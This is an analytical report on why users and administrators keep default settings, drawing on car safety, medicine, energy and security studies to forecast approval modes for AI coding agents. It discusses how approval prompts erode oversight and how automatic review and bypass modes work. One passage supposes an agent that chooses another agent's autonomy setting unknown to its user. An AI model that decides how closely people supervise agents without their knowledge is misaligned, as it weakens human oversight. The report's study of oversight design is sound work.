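The division predicts the 2016 gap between lane systems and front crash prevention. A lane alarm can go off often in ordinary driving, for example when someone changes lanes without signalling, while a front crash warning is rare. But the gap may also reflect effort, because drivers could turn off most of the lane systems with one button, while front crash prevention took more work to turn off. The Volvo XC90 suggests that effort mattered. Turning off its lane keeping took several menu steps, and the system was on in 86% of those cars.

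By 2023, carmakers had moved the lane system's control into a menu in over half the vehicles in the sample, and most had replaced beeps with vibration. Cox said in IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) that the new designs were "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". After allowing for manufacturer, age and mileage, Cox and colleagues found that systems behind a menu were 15% more likely to be on than systems with a button.

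Nobody assigned these designs at random, and the second sample leaned heavily towards Mazda and Volvo, whose owners nearly all kept the system on, so the redesign accounts for only part of the rise from 51% to 87%. But use of lane prevention did rise at Ford, Honda and Volvo between the two studies, and the two brands that still relied on beeps had the lowest rates in 2023.

A change in what the systems do probably helped as well. Fewer than half the vehicles could steer themselves back into the lane in 2016, but 99% could by 2023. In both studies, drivers were more likely to leave such a system on than one that only gave warnings. A system that steers does part of the work that a warning leaves to the driver. Similarly, automatic review makes most of the decisions that manual approval passes to the user.

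The 14% for audible speed warnings may partly reflect a default of off, although it looks like the clearest rejection of an interrupting feature. The manual for one 2017 Mazda shows that the warning was off from the factory. If all the Mazdas were like that, the 2% with the sound on had owners who turned it on themselves. The same caution applies to the visual warning, which was on in 22% of Mazdas but 70% of vehicles overall.

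Cox and colleagues also provide a small test of whether interruptions gradually lead drivers to switch a feature off. If they do, the feature should be off more often in cars that have travelled further. Each extra 10,000 miles was associated with a 2% lower likelihood that the lane system was on, but each extra year of age was associated with a 2% higher likelihood, so the two roughly cancel out for a car driven 10,000 miles a year. Comparing old and new cars at one moment is a weak way to study change over time, since older cars have different systems and different owners, but this comparison gives no sign of a steady yearly decline. Perhaps drivers who dislike the alarm switch it off in the first few weeks and the rest get used to it.

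### How many interruptions a user will put up with

The cases that fit badly, Vista's prompts and front crash warnings, both interrupt, but not often, and many people think they are worth having. It is therefore more accurate to treat interruption as a matter of degree than to sort settings into silent ones and ones that interrupt.

Suppose the alternative to the present setting is silent. Let *n* be the number of interruptions a day, *c* the time each one costs, and *v* the daily value the user places on having them, measured in the same units. The daily gain from switching is then *b* = *nc* − *v*. Putting this into the earlier rule, with *k* as the switching cost and β as the weight a user gives to everything after today, she switches once

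*n* > ((1 − β)*k* + *v*) / *c*

Take a user with β = 0.7 who loses five seconds to each prompt. If she needs ten minutes to find the setting and work out what to change, and sees no value in the prompts, she will put up with 0.3 × 600 / 5 = 36 a day. The other cells of this table use the same invented figures:

| Most prompts a day she will accept | Switching takes ten minutes | Switching takes five seconds |
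|---|---|---|
| She sees no value in the prompts | 36 | 0 |
| She values them at two minutes a day | 60 | 24 |

Vista belongs on the left of this table, and few of its users came near their limit. Front crash prevention also took some effort to turn off, and drivers who trusted it had a reason to keep it even when it was occasionally wrong. Cox and colleagues cite theoretical work in which continued use of a system depends largely on how much people trust it and how useful they find it, and each new experience can change both. In the formula, a false alarm adds a cost and also lowers *v*.

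Manual approval in a coding agent is a setting that interrupts. The agent may ask for approval many times an hour, and the user can often turn the setting off with a keystroke or an option in the prompt itself. Users therefore keep it on mainly because they trust that the prompts are useful. That trust is hard to build when nearly every request is harmless, because a user who never sees a prompt lead her to block a harmful action has little evidence that the prompts are worth her time.

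The formula leaves out the irritation that builds up with repeated prompts. DeVaan's threshold of two prompts per session suggests that the third irritates users more than the first. The formula also counts every prompt the same, although one that breaks a programmer's concentration may take her several minutes to recover from. Both omissions make frequent prompts look better in the table than they are.

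### The prediction for autonomy settings

The prediction is that manual approval will erode as a default, while a default of acting without asking will hold. Both can happen at the hypothetical company where 40 of every 100 users were passive after 90 days. Suppose three more months of prompts lead 25 of those 40 to leave manual approval too. The share keeping it as a default falls from 55% to 30%. The share keeping automatic review as a default stays at 85%, because those 25 users would have stayed there anyway.

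Interruptions therefore reduce the share of passive users. When the choice is between manual approval and automatic review, a forecaster should lower the starting estimate of 25% towards 5% as users see more prompts. The forecaster should raise it towards 60% or beyond only if both options are quiet and hard to compare. Even when few users are passive, they are likely to keep automatic review if it is the default, because most of those who stop being passive end up preferring it.

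Manual approval can erode without any change to the setting. A user can save allow-rules until the number of prompts falls below her limit, and then stay in manual approval. She can also press "yes" without reading, which lowers *c* and so makes the setting easier to keep. Setting retention may then level off at a fairly high figure while behaviour retention keeps falling, a pattern compatible with Vista's 88%.

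What users switch to when prompts annoy them depends on which other settings are available. Vista offered only all the prompts or none, while Windows 7 added levels in between. Automatic review is a similar middle option for an agent. If it is missing or hard to find, more of the people who give up on manual approval will probably switch to bypass mode.

The default of acting without asking also interrupts users sometimes, because automatic review sometimes blocks an action they wanted. Each block counts towards *n*. A reviewer that blocks too much would push people towards bypass mode, just as prompts push them out of manual approval. A serious accident could also make users notice a setting they had never considered, as a jump in the electricity bill seems to have done for some households in Sacramento.

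A developer could test the prediction by randomly assigning new users to the two defaults and following both groups for six months. The prediction is wrong if users are at least as likely to keep manual approval as automatic review. A more precise test would compare heavy and light users within the manual group. If interruptions cause people to leave manual approval, they should leave after a certain number of prompts. Someone who uses the agent all day should then switch within weeks, while someone who uses it only on Sundays may still be in manual approval at the end of the year.

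## Adjusting for users' knowledge and experience

Two users can see the same prompts and still treat a default very differently. The more sophisticated user may be more likely to override it, but sophistication can mean several things. She may know the subject, such as what a shell command can do to a computer, have enough experience with the product to know where its settings are, or have a strong preference for one of the options. A security engineer on her first day with an agent knows the subject but not the product, while an office worker who has used it daily for a year may know the product without understanding the commands it runs.

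The switching rule suggests that product experience, subject knowledge and a strong preference should all weaken a default the user dislikes. Product experience lowers the switching cost *k*, because the user doesn't have to search for the menu. Subject knowledge also lowers *k*, because it makes it easier to work out which option is better. A strong preference raises the daily gain *b*. The earlier evidence was mixed. Experience seemed to weaken the default in the office thermostat study but made no clear difference in the one on privacy boxes.

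### Evidence that knowledge weakens defaults

Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, asked 825 people to make five financial decisions, such as which of two credit card debts to pay off first. The right answer to each was the one that would save the most money. For each person and decision, the researchers randomly preselected the right answer, a wrong answer or nothing. People chose correctly 78% of the time when the right answer was preselected, 71% when nothing was, and 62% when a wrong answer was.

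The effect was more than twice as large among people in the lower half for socioeconomic status, a measure that combined income, education and occupation. This difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for financial knowledge and numeracy. Across their studies, nudges typically influenced people below average in status, numeracy or relevant knowledge two to five times as much as people above average.

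The design explains part of this pattern, because someone who knows the right answer will choose it whatever the default is. But people with less financial knowledge also kept the preselected option more often when choosing a laptop, a painkiller or flight insurance, where there was no right answer.

Knowledge seems to reduce people's reliance on defaults mainly when it concerns the subject they are deciding about. In April 2020, Mrkva and colleagues asked 305 people how they should behave during the COVID-19 pandemic, for example how to disinfect surfaces. People who were good with health-related numbers relied less on the default, but financial knowledge made no clear difference. In another of the studies, scores on a test of general reasoning ability didn't clearly predict who followed nudges.

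People were also bad at predicting how much a default would affect them. In the first study, they expected to answer correctly 65% of the time when the right answer was preselected and 64% when a wrong one was. A developer therefore can't learn much about how strongly its default affects users by surveying them.

A more extreme case involved people who study the subject for a living. Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2011), in *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option*, used the registration form for a 2008 conference of environmental economists. Participants who were flying in could pay €10 or €40, depending on where they came from, to offset the carbon emissions of their flight. The form randomly preselected paying, not paying or neither:

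| Preselected option | Share who paid |
|---|---|
| Not paying | 39.3% |
| Paying | 43.2% |
| Neither, so participants had to choose | 46.8% |

In the carbon-offset experiment with environmental economists, the default effect was only 4 percentage points and not statistically significant. With 240 participants split three ways, the margin of error is about 15 points in either direction. The result is hard to reconcile with the pooled average of 27 points, but a moderate effect remains possible. As Mrkva and colleagues point out, the experiment also had no comparison group of people without expertise. Environmental economists know more about carbon offsets than most people, but many will also have already decided whether they believe in them, so the experiment can't separate knowledge from strength of preference.

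Danish tax records, which cover the whole population, show how few people override a default. In *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowdout in Retirement Savings Accounts*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2012) studied 41 million observations of Danes' savings. In 1999, the government cut the subsidy on one kind of pension account for people in the top tax bracket. Only 19% of existing contributors responded, mostly by stopping their contributions, and the other 81% carried on as before.

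Chetty and colleagues estimate that about 85% of Danes are passive savers, who don't adjust their own contributions when an employer or the government changes automatic contributions. The active savers tended to be wealthier or older, or to have training in economics. But passivity can't be confined to the unsophisticated, because even if every active saver belonged to the wealthier half of the population, 70% of that half would still be passive.

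The subsidy cut affected people opening a new pension that year much more than those who already had one. Whether someone responds therefore depends partly on whether they are already making a decision, which is a reason to forecast new and existing users separately.

### Doctors and preset prescriptions

Doctors are a good test of whether experts follow defaults, because they know their subject and use the same software every day. They write prescriptions and order tests in an electronic health record, which often fills in part of the order, such as the number of tablets. Doctors can type over these values.

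The best-designed of these studies is a randomised trial, *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021), which covered 21,331 opioid painkiller prescriptions at 32 primary care sites and 4 emergency departments. Setting the default to 10 tablets modestly raised the share of prescriptions for 10 or fewer, by 7.6 percentage points.

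Studies that compare prescribing before and after a change in the default often report larger effects. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, a 2025 study, examined statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that many patients take for years. When the default supply changed to 90 days, the share of prescriptions for that length rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. After adjustment using a thyroid drug as a comparison, the increase was 20.3 percentage points.

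Before the change, Black and Hispanic patients and patients from poorer areas were less likely to get a 90-day supply. Afterwards, most of these gaps disappeared, although a smaller one remained for Hispanic patients. If the shorter prescriptions had reflected firm medical judgements, doctors would have kept writing them.

*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, describes a hospital that wanted doctors to order a platelet count after a blood transfusion. The hospital made the test the default, then later removed that default. Doctors ordered the test for 7% of patients before the default, 59.4% while it was in place, and 7.5% after it was removed. The default changed what these doctors ordered despite their medical training, but following it didn't give them a lasting habit of ordering the test.

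The same change can also affect prescribing of some drugs much more than others. Another review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, describes a 2015 study by Patel and colleagues of 255 American physicians. When physicians in the intervention group searched for a brand-name drug, the system listed only the cheaper generic versions. Relative to the control group, generic prescribing rose by 10.5 points for beta blockers, which treat heart conditions, and by 4 points for statins. For a group of stomach drugs, it rose by 2.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.

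### Whether senior doctors resist more

If experience protects people from defaults, senior doctors should follow them less than trainees do. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups at a hospital in Memphis. Until March 2018, the hospital's system filled in 20 tablets whenever someone prescribed the emergency department's most common opioid. The hospital then left the quantity blank, so prescribers had to enter a number. The average prescription fell from 18.16 tablets to 15.35, and the median from 20 to 12.

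| Prescriber | Estimated change in tablets per prescription |
|---|---|
| Senior emergency doctors | −4.9 |
| Emergency doctors in training | −5.1 |
| Emergency nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −6.3 |
| Senior surgeons | −5.3 |
| Surgeons in training | −0.3 (not significant) |
| Surgical nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the emergency department, senior doctors changed their prescribing about as much as trainees did, so experience hadn't noticeably protected them from the default's influence. Among surgeons, only the senior ones changed. Because the senior surgeons were treating similar patients, Lord and colleagues suspect that prescribing 20 had become a habit for the junior surgical staff. If they are right, the old default kept influencing the less experienced prescribers after it was gone.

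The study covers one hospital over eight months, when American doctors were under growing pressure to prescribe fewer opioids. That pressure probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because it should have affected junior surgical staff as well. *By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) also reports a decrease after another emergency department removed a 20-tablet default. But Lord and colleagues cite two studies in which removing a default made little difference, and suggest that this was partly because the default in those studies was only 15 tablets.

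These studies may overstate how well changing a default works. All nine changes of default in the review that described the platelet tests had the intended result, possibly because hospitals are less likely to write up their failures. The randomised trial's 7.6 points is therefore a better guide to a typical effect than the 52 points for platelet counts.

### Why a doctor with a clear view accepts a preset number

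A doctor may be certain that a patient with a broken wrist needs a few days of strong painkillers but have no firm opinion on whether to prescribe 12 tablets or 20. Suppose she would write 12 if the quantity box were empty but considers anything from 8 to 20 reasonable. She would accept a default of 10 or 20 but replace a default of 40 with 12. Her expertise determines the range she considers reasonable, and a default within that range determines how many tablets she prescribes. This would also explain why removing a default of 15 changed so little, since many doctors would have written a number close to 15 anyway.

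The box also resets to the default number of tablets for each patient, so a doctor who wants a different number has to override it every time. Typing takes only a second or two, but doctors write many prescriptions, and some already object to the time they spend on software. For this reason, Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020) counted keystrokes as well as prescriptions in *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing*. An autonomy setting usually stays changed, so experts should find its default easier to override than a preset number of tablets.

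She may also assume that someone at the hospital chose the number carefully. *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces*, a working paper on default effects, argues that a default's influence can depend on who set it as well as on who is choosing. A doctor has more reason to trust her own hospital's default than a drug company's. In Memphis, that trust would have been misplaced, because the hospital had introduced the 20-tablet default to speed up prescribing. She is also unlikely to find out that the number was too high, since patients rarely come back to complain about leftover tablets.

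Defaults can help even experts act on their own intentions. Clinicians at a hospital in Bristol intended to use less starch solution, a fluid given through a drip, but intention alone had not been enough. *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool* (Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues, 2013) reports that average use fell from 480 ml per patient to 21 ml after the hospital removed starch from a prescribing template. Staff could still order it elsewhere in the system. Removing an option from a menu is a stronger step than changing the preselected one, and opinion about starch may also have shifted during the four years of data.

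### What this means for three kinds of user

Experts may override a default when they have a firm preference and the choice matters to them, but accept it on details they regard as minor or already settled. This would explain both sets of evidence, since many of the environmental economists had strong views about what they were deciding, while the doctors were mostly accepting details. It is the most plausible reading of the separate results, but it still needs a direct test because no study here gave the same experts both kinds of choice.

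The figures from Mrkva and colleagues give a rough idea of how much to adjust the starting estimate. Suppose 25% of all users are passive, and the default has two to five times as much influence on the less knowledgeable half as on the more knowledgeable half. Then about 33–42% of the less knowledgeable half would be passive, compared with 8–17% of the rest. Those ratios come mainly from questions about money and health, so they may differ for software.

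A developer who uses a coding agent every day probably belongs near the bottom of the lower range for the choice between manual approval and automatic review. She knows what the commands do, can change the setting in seconds and sees its effects all day. But we can't predict from this which setting she will choose. She might insist on approving everything in a project that handles payments and turn off all checks in a throwaway one, and experienced users of Claude Code do approve more actions automatically. The forecast for developers therefore depends less on the share of passive users and more on *q*, the share of the remaining users who would choose the default anyway. For smaller settings, such as which websites the sandbox allows, the same developer may accept the default, much as a doctor accepts a default of 20 tablets.

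Occasional office users are more likely to keep the default, whichever it is. They may not know that the setting exists, and they don't use the agent enough for prompts to bother them much. A forecaster could start with an estimate of around 40% passive for this group, and go higher if both options are quiet. The default matters most for these users, so a company that can offer only one should choose it with them in mind. Löfgren and colleagues recommend the same to policymakers, since defaults influence inexperienced people most.

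Experts from other fields are the easiest users to misjudge. A tax lawyer trying an agent for the first time is educated, careful and used to making decisions, but the pandemic questions suggest that knowledge of one subject offers little protection against defaults in another. She should count as a beginner on the choice of approval mode. But she may have firm views about whether the agent should be allowed to open client files, and will look for a way to stop it if it tries. If she becomes a regular user, the forecast for her should move towards the developer's, but only as far as she learns what the agent's actions do.

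### When an AI agent does the choosing

Sometimes the user never sees the default because she asks an AI agent to install and configure a tool for her. The available experiments suggest that defaults have considerable influence on agents, even though agents can change a setting with almost no effort.

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight language models play a game that researchers had already run with people. Each round offers two or five baskets of prizes. The player knows how many points each kind of prize is worth but must spend points to find out how many of each a basket holds. In half the rounds, the game first offers the basket with the most prizes in total as a default, which the player can accept or decline.

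People chose that basket 51% of the time when the game didn't offer it as a default and 88% when it did. Without the default, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku chose it about as often as people did, but with the default they chose it almost every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human figure with the default, at 89–91%. But unless Gemini had seen examples of human play, it always declined the default at first, then often ended up choosing the same basket anyway.

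Accepting the default was a reasonable strategy in this game. GPT-4o's average score rose from 163 points to 180 when it was offered a default, while the human average rose from 161 to 175, and perfect play would have earned 184. But the models that always accepted the default did so even when another basket was better. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove their sensitivity to nudges.

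The models follow some kinds of nudge less often than people do, so it would be too simple to treat agents as unusually passive users. When the game suggested another basket after the player had already chosen one, people switched 34% of the time, compared with 13% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 15% for o3-mini. These models are also several generations old by late 2026, and choosing baskets is very different from configuring software. A newer agent might read the documentation, compare the options and ask its user what she wants.

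If current agents behave like GPT-4o in this game, a tool's default will hold even more firmly when an agent installs the tool. Suppose a user asks her agent to set up a second agent, and the first agent accepts the preselected autonomy setting. It has then decided how closely a person will supervise the second. The developer will record that the user kept the default, although she may never have known there was a choice.

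## Adjusting for enterprises and their administrators

In a company, the person who uses an AI agent often isn't the person who chooses its autonomy setting. An administrator, usually someone in IT or security, can choose once for thousands of colleagues. The forecast so far is based on users choosing their own settings. For enterprise customers, a forecaster has to predict what administrators will do, and then what employees will do within the limits administrators set.

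### Why an administrator decides differently

The switching rule compares the effort of changing a setting with the daily gain from the change. In a company, one person makes the effort and another gets the gain. An engineer who dislikes approval prompts loses minutes to them every day, while the administrator who could switch them off only loses time to complaints about them.

An administrator may also have to justify the change to others. If an agent deletes a customer database, someone will ask who allowed it to run unsupervised, and an auditor may want to see the reasons in writing. The change itself may take two minutes in a console, but for 5,000 people it can also need approval from the security and legal teams, and a message to staff. All of this makes switching harder. But a large company may employ someone to review settings, which removes much of the inattention that keeps ordinary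 users on a default.

An administrator can fix the vendor's default for everyone, pin a different setting, or leave the choice to staff. Let *f* be the share of employees whose administrator fixes the vendor's default, *s* the share whose administrator leaves the choice to them, and *r* the retention rate among people who can choose. Then

share of employees on the vendor's default = *f* + *s* × *r*

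Everyone else has an administrator who pinned a different setting. If *f* is 20%, *s* is 50% and *r* is 85%, then 62.5% of employees are on the default. If *r* is only 55%, the figure is 47.5%. The 30-point fall in individual retention lowers the total by only 15 points, because half of the employees can't choose their own setting.

The effect of an administrator's inaction on this formula depends on the product. When a vendor switches on a sign-in rule for a whole company, the rule applies to every employee until the administrator removes it, so inaction adds to *f*. In Claude Code, inaction adds to *s* because it leaves employees free to change modes.

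### Businesses on a green electricity tariff

Businesses kept a green electricity default about as often as households did, although their accounts departments and reason to cut costs might have led them to examine it more closely. Two Swiss suppliers, one in 2009 and the other in 2016, moved existing customers from a conventional tariff to a renewable one unless they objected. Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2021), in *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults*, found that around 80% of both household and business customers stayed with the green tariff, and that the effect was largely stable for at least four years.

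University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change* gives the share of customers on the conventional tariff at each supplier:

| Customers | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A, households | 97% | 15% |
| Supplier A, small and medium-sized businesses | 97% | 23% |
| Supplier B, households | 98.8% | 11% |
| Supplier B, small and medium-sized businesses | 99.3% | 15.3% |

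In the sixth year, 80% of supplier A's households and 71% of its smaller businesses were still on the green tariff. Businesses left somewhat more often than households, as Gewinner (2019) also found from one utility's records in *Default Rules as a Soft Incentive in Promoting Renewable Energy Uptake*. But this difference is small compared with the default effect in either group.

*Heterogeneity in the effects of green energy defaults*, a set of earlier slides by the same researchers (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2017), covers 7,889 businesses at the supplier that switched in 2016. After the change, renewable power cost a business about 12 centimes per kilowatt-hour by day, and conventional power about 11. A business using 8,000 kWh a year, the smallest in the data, could save around 80 francs a year by switching back, and one using a million kWh could save around 10,000. The default effect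 was between 81 and 83 percentage points in every quartile of electricity use, although the rule predicts that heavier users would leave more often.

Businesses may have stayed because they saw no obvious rise in their rate. The conventional tariff had also cost them about 12 centimes by day before the change, so a business that did nothing was giving up a saving, which is much easier to overlook than a higher bill. That can't be the whole explanation, because the daytime rate for passive households rose from 26 to 29 centimes and even more of them stayed. In a larger business, the employee who would have to arrange the switch may also gain nothing from the lower bill, though the data can't show whether this mattered.

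No comparison group kept the old default, and the extra cost of renewable power for businesses fell from 3 centimes to 1 when the default changed. Some businesses might have switched at the lower price even without the new default. But only about 0.5% had chosen the renewable tariff before the change, so the price cut is unlikely to explain most of the jump to 83%.

### Who can change the default, and whom it favours

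Company law has defaults too. Some American states have "fair price" laws, which protect shareholders in a takeover. A bidder who doesn't pay a fair price for all the shares must win approval from a large majority of shareholders. In Georgia a company has this protection only if it opts in, while in many other states it has it unless it opts out.

*Menus Matter* (Ayres, 2006) reports results from an early version of the law professor Yair Listokin's comparison of company charters. Companies that went public in Georgia after the law passed were 37 percentage points less likely to have fair price protection than similar companies in opt-out states. Some legal scholars had argued that such defaults hardly matter because companies have lawyers and the stakes in a takeover are high, so firms will write the rules they want.

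Listokin also found that companies leave a default more often when the law spells out the alternative. In Georgia, where the statute expressly lets companies opt in, 57% did. In states with the same default and no such clause, companies could still adopt the same protection, but only 20% did. Ayres cautions that other differences between the states might explain this gap. If the result carries over to software, more companies will leave a default through a clearly labelled switch in an administrator's console than through an equivalent workaround they have to discover, such as emptying Cursor's allowlist.

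*What Do Corporate Default Rules and Menus Do?* (Listokin, 2009) also reports that companies were considerably less likely to change defaults that favoured management than defaults that favoured investors. People within a company therefore have different preferences, and how long a default lasts depends partly on whether it suits those who can change it. For an AI agent, those people may be security staff whose managers judge them on incidents, while the engineers who want fewer interruptions have no access to the setting.

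### How many settings administrators touch

Administrators of business software leave most settings alone. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, examined the configurations of many thousands of customers of a commercial storage system, which professional administrators mostly run. They also collected configuration files that users of two open-source programs, the Apache web server and the MySQL database, had posted online:

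| Software | Settings studied | Changed by more than half of users | Changed by fewer than 1% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial storage system | 412 | 6.1% | 54.1% |
| Apache | 90 | 16.7% | 31.1% |
| MySQL | 221 | 10.0% | 49.8% |

Many of these defaults were probably fine, but Xu and colleagues also studied user-reported configuration errors and found that 17.5% to 53.3% of them, depending on the software, came from wrongly keeping a default. In one case, users of the data-processing system Hadoop had kept a default that stored their data in a temporary folder. When the machines restarted, the users lost the data on a dozen of them. Xu and colleagues suggest that people keep whatever works on the first run and don't examine the rest.

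An autonomy setting is more likely to get attention than most of those 412. Administrators more often changed settings with a visible effect, such as turning on a backup service, than settings for the software's internal workings. The choice between manual approval and automatic review is highly visible. Less visible settings, such as the list of websites a sandbox allows, are more likely to stay at the vendor's default, even in a company with a careful administrator.

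### What happened when Microsoft switched on security defaults

Microsoft's experience with multi-factor authentication is a closer comparison, because this security control interrupts people to ask for a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a confirmation on a phone. Business customers originally had to turn it on themselves, and few did. Microsoft then made it free, and when that barely helped, it changed the default. In October 2019 it introduced security defaults, a package of protections including multi-factor authentication, for new business customers. In 2022 it began extending the package to existing ones.

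Microsoft later published these figures for use among its business customers:

| Stage | Share of users with multi-factor authentication |
|---|---|
| 2017, opt-in | 0.7% |
| About a year after it became free in 2018 | 1.8% |
| After it was on by default for new organisations | Over 25% |
| 2023, with the default reaching existing organisations | Just over 37% |

Microsoft says changes in work during the pandemic explain part of the rise to 25%. The starting point is also uncertain. In *Introducing security defaults*, Weinert (2020), who led identity security at Microsoft, estimated that about 9% of users at organisations ever encountered the extra check. Weinert called this the most optimistic measure, and it is broader than monthly use. On either measure, years of promoting the check and offering it free had achieved much less than the new default did.

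Very few organisations opted out at first. Weinert reported that, within about three months of the launch, Microsoft had switched the package on for more than 60,000 new organisations and over 5,000 others had opted in. Only a few hundred of all these organisations, or roughly 1%, had opted out. Microsoft later reported that more than 80% of new organisations left the package on, so as many as a fifth may have opted out in the longer run.

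More than 94% of the existing organisations kept the default, but Microsoft had chosen them because they were unlikely to object. The rollout targeted customers who had never changed a security setting (Weinert, 2022, *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*). Their administrators got an email and then a prompt at sign-in, which they could accept, refuse or put off for up to 14 days. With that much notice, few can have kept the default because they hadn't heard of it. Many of these companies had no security specialists, and often no IT team, so working out an alternative would have been hard.

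Those who left this default often kept its protection. Most of the early opt-outs were moving to Conditional Access, a set of more detailed controls that can also require a second proof of identity. Setting retention therefore understated behaviour retention here, but it overstates it when a user keeps manual approval and stops reading the prompts.

The setting lasted well for three reasons, even though it interrupts people. The check appeared mostly when someone used a new device or app, so it was less frequent than a coding agent's prompts. Ordinary employees couldn't turn it off. Administrators could, and they had to pass the check at every sign-in, but they would have had to justify removing a protection from the whole company.

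Counting organisations can mislead about how many people a default reaches. Suppose 90 small companies have 20 employees each and 10 large ones have 2,000 each. If 81 of the small companies and 4 of the large ones keep a default, 85% of companies have kept it, but only 44% of employees work under it. This may partly explain why Microsoft could report retention above 80% among organisations while just over a third of users had multi-factor authentication.

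### What administrators can control in an AI agent

Claude Code's managed settings let an administrator fix the mode in which an organisation's sessions start and disable auto mode or bypass mode. Anthropic's documentation states that employees can't re-enable either mode if it is disabled in managed settings. Changing these settings can also require a second person, because someone who can't open the settings page in the online console must ask an account owner to make the change, according to Anthropic's guide.

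Setting the starting mode and disabling the other modes are separate controls. A company that wants a person to approve every command has to disable the other modes as well as start everyone in Manual, since an employee might switch modes during a session. It also has to deal with employees' allow-rules, which let commands run without a prompt even in Manual. Anthropic describes an option that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from employees' own files.

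When Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans, it kept the change opt-in for enterprise customers for the time being so that their administrators could review it. Microsoft had been similarly cautious with a later group of sign-in policies, giving administrators 90 days during which the software only recorded what each policy would have done. Such notice makes a deliberate decision more likely, but it doesn't necessarily lead many companies to refuse, as Microsoft's 94% shows.

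### Three companies that chose automatic review

Anthropic has published accounts of customers that use auto mode. It picked these companies to illustrate a product it was promoting, so the accounts can show how a company comes to use auto mode but not how common that is.

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes Garner's platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, who describes the earlier routine of maintaining lists of approved commands as tedious. He and most of his colleagues now use auto mode in every session, so the number who always use it is smaller than the 550 who got it by default. Garner also keeps records of what its agents do, and Magnussen says that letting everyone build their own workflows without such records would be very dangerous.

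At Gusto, a company that serves small businesses, the alternative to auto mode was often no checks. Anthropic says frequent prompts were pushing engineers towards bypass mode. If Gusto had pinned Manual, which looks like the strictest choice, and left bypass available, the result might have been the least oversight. Gusto's own analysis found that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of its sessions after mid-May 2026. This figure doesn't show how much harm the blocks prevented, because we don't know how many of those actions were dangerous.

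Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had considered bypass mode too dangerous to allow, for security and legal reasons. One of its engineers, Kai Zhou, had started building his own substitute, in which a small model approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He dropped the project when auto mode arrived. So a company can reject bypass mode and still be eager to stop approving every action manually.

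Employees at these companies also go back to supervising the agent more closely for some work. Zhou checks each comment himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. A Gusto engineer verifies each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If administrators had locked auto mode on for every session, they would have removed a precaution that some of their most experienced staff take.

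### What surveys of companies add

Several surveys have asked companies how much independence they give AI agents, and the answers vary enormously with the question:

- A Harvard Business Review survey found that only 6% of companies fully trust agents with core business processes, Fortune (2025) reported.
- In G2's *Bounded Autonomy*, a report by the software review site G2, 77% require human approval for sensitive work. More than half mainly use people to review exceptions, which is closer to automatic review than to manual approval.
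- The cloud services company Caylent found that 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents change live systems if the right safeguards were in place, and 59.5% said their organisations already run agents autonomously in production, according to Millares (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds*.

These results can all be true. A company might let an agent restart a server at night but require a signature before it sends a payment. The phrase "the right safeguards" also lets each respondent imagine safeguards they would accept, so nearly everyone can agree. Caylent sells cloud services and G2 runs a software marketplace, so both have a commercial interest in the market.

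Deloitte's 2026 survey is more useful for forecasting whether defaults will hold, although Deloitte also advises companies on AI. About 80% of the organisations it surveyed lacked mature ways of governing agents, such as clear rules on which decisions need a person's approval. A company without such rules has no policy requiring its administrator to override the vendor's default, and may not have decided who should review the setting.

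Even a company with a policy may not know which agents its employees use. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that adoption is widespread and decentralised, that most organisations use several platforms, and that some agents run without official approval. Zenity, a security company that benefits if companies worry about this problem, paid for the survey. But an employee who dislikes a locked setting can open a different agent on a personal account, and the administrator's figures will still show full compliance.

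None of these surveys measures how many administrators have pinned a particular mode, so a forecaster can use them as reasons to adjust *f* and *s* but not to determine their values.

### When to expect an override

An organisation that handles regulated data is more likely to make a deliberate decision about the setting, but a forecaster shouldn't assume from this alone that it will choose manual approval. Claude Code already starts in Manual for organisations that use its configuration for American health-privacy law, so some of the most cautious customers don't need to change the default. Garner Health works in healthcare but chose auto mode for everyone.

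A recent incident has a similar effect. Weinert wrote in 2020 that small businesses and individual developers "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked". An accident with an agent would give an administrator a reason to look at the setting and make it much easier to get colleagues to approve a change.

Companies with a dedicated security team are also more likely to replace a default. Microsoft recommends its security defaults to organisations that don't know where to start, and advises those with complex requirements to use more detailed controls. The same will probably be true of agent defaults. A security team may accept automatic review for ordinary coding, disable bypass, and add its own list of forbidden commands, keeping the vendor's mode but changing much of what it allows.

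Finally, an administrator has more reason to object to a default that changes who is responsible for a mistake. When a company allows automatic review, a model approves commands that a named employee would otherwise have approved. A legal department may prefer to have the employee's approval on record, even if the employee never read the request. This motive is plausible but unmeasured, though risk and liability were the most common constraint on autonomy in G2's survey, at 54%.

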